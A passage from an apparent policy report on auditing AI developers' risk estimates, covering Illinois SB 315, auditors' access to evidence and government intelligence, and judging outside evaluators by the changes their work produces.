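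Illinois legislators wrote audits into a bill, SB 315. A developer would find an audit required by statute harder to abandon than a voluntary one. An audit's usefulness depends on what the auditor has to check. An auditor who checks only whether the developer followed its own framework could report full compliance for the invented claim even if its estimate of 1 in 1,000 were ten times too low. To challenge the estimate, the auditor would need the evidence behind each of the five numbers, the right to commission tests, and permission to publish a different figure.

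The competence to check an estimate is also hard to find in one place. Koessler and colleagues point out that developers know what their AI models can do and how people use them, while governments hold intelligence about malicious actors and society's weak points. An auditor of the invented claim would need the developer's records to check the 0.5 for the first step, and probably government intelligence to check the 2 serious attempts a year. Koessler and colleagues expected that regulators might have to make their own estimates, which would also guard against a developer producing a low estimate to get under a limit.

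The FDIC judges validators' influence by whether their work has led to actual changes. The same test could apply to outside evaluators of AI if developers published each change the evaluators asked for and what the developer did about it. The best-known halts of 2026 would add little to that record, because they followed incidents or the developers' own tests.
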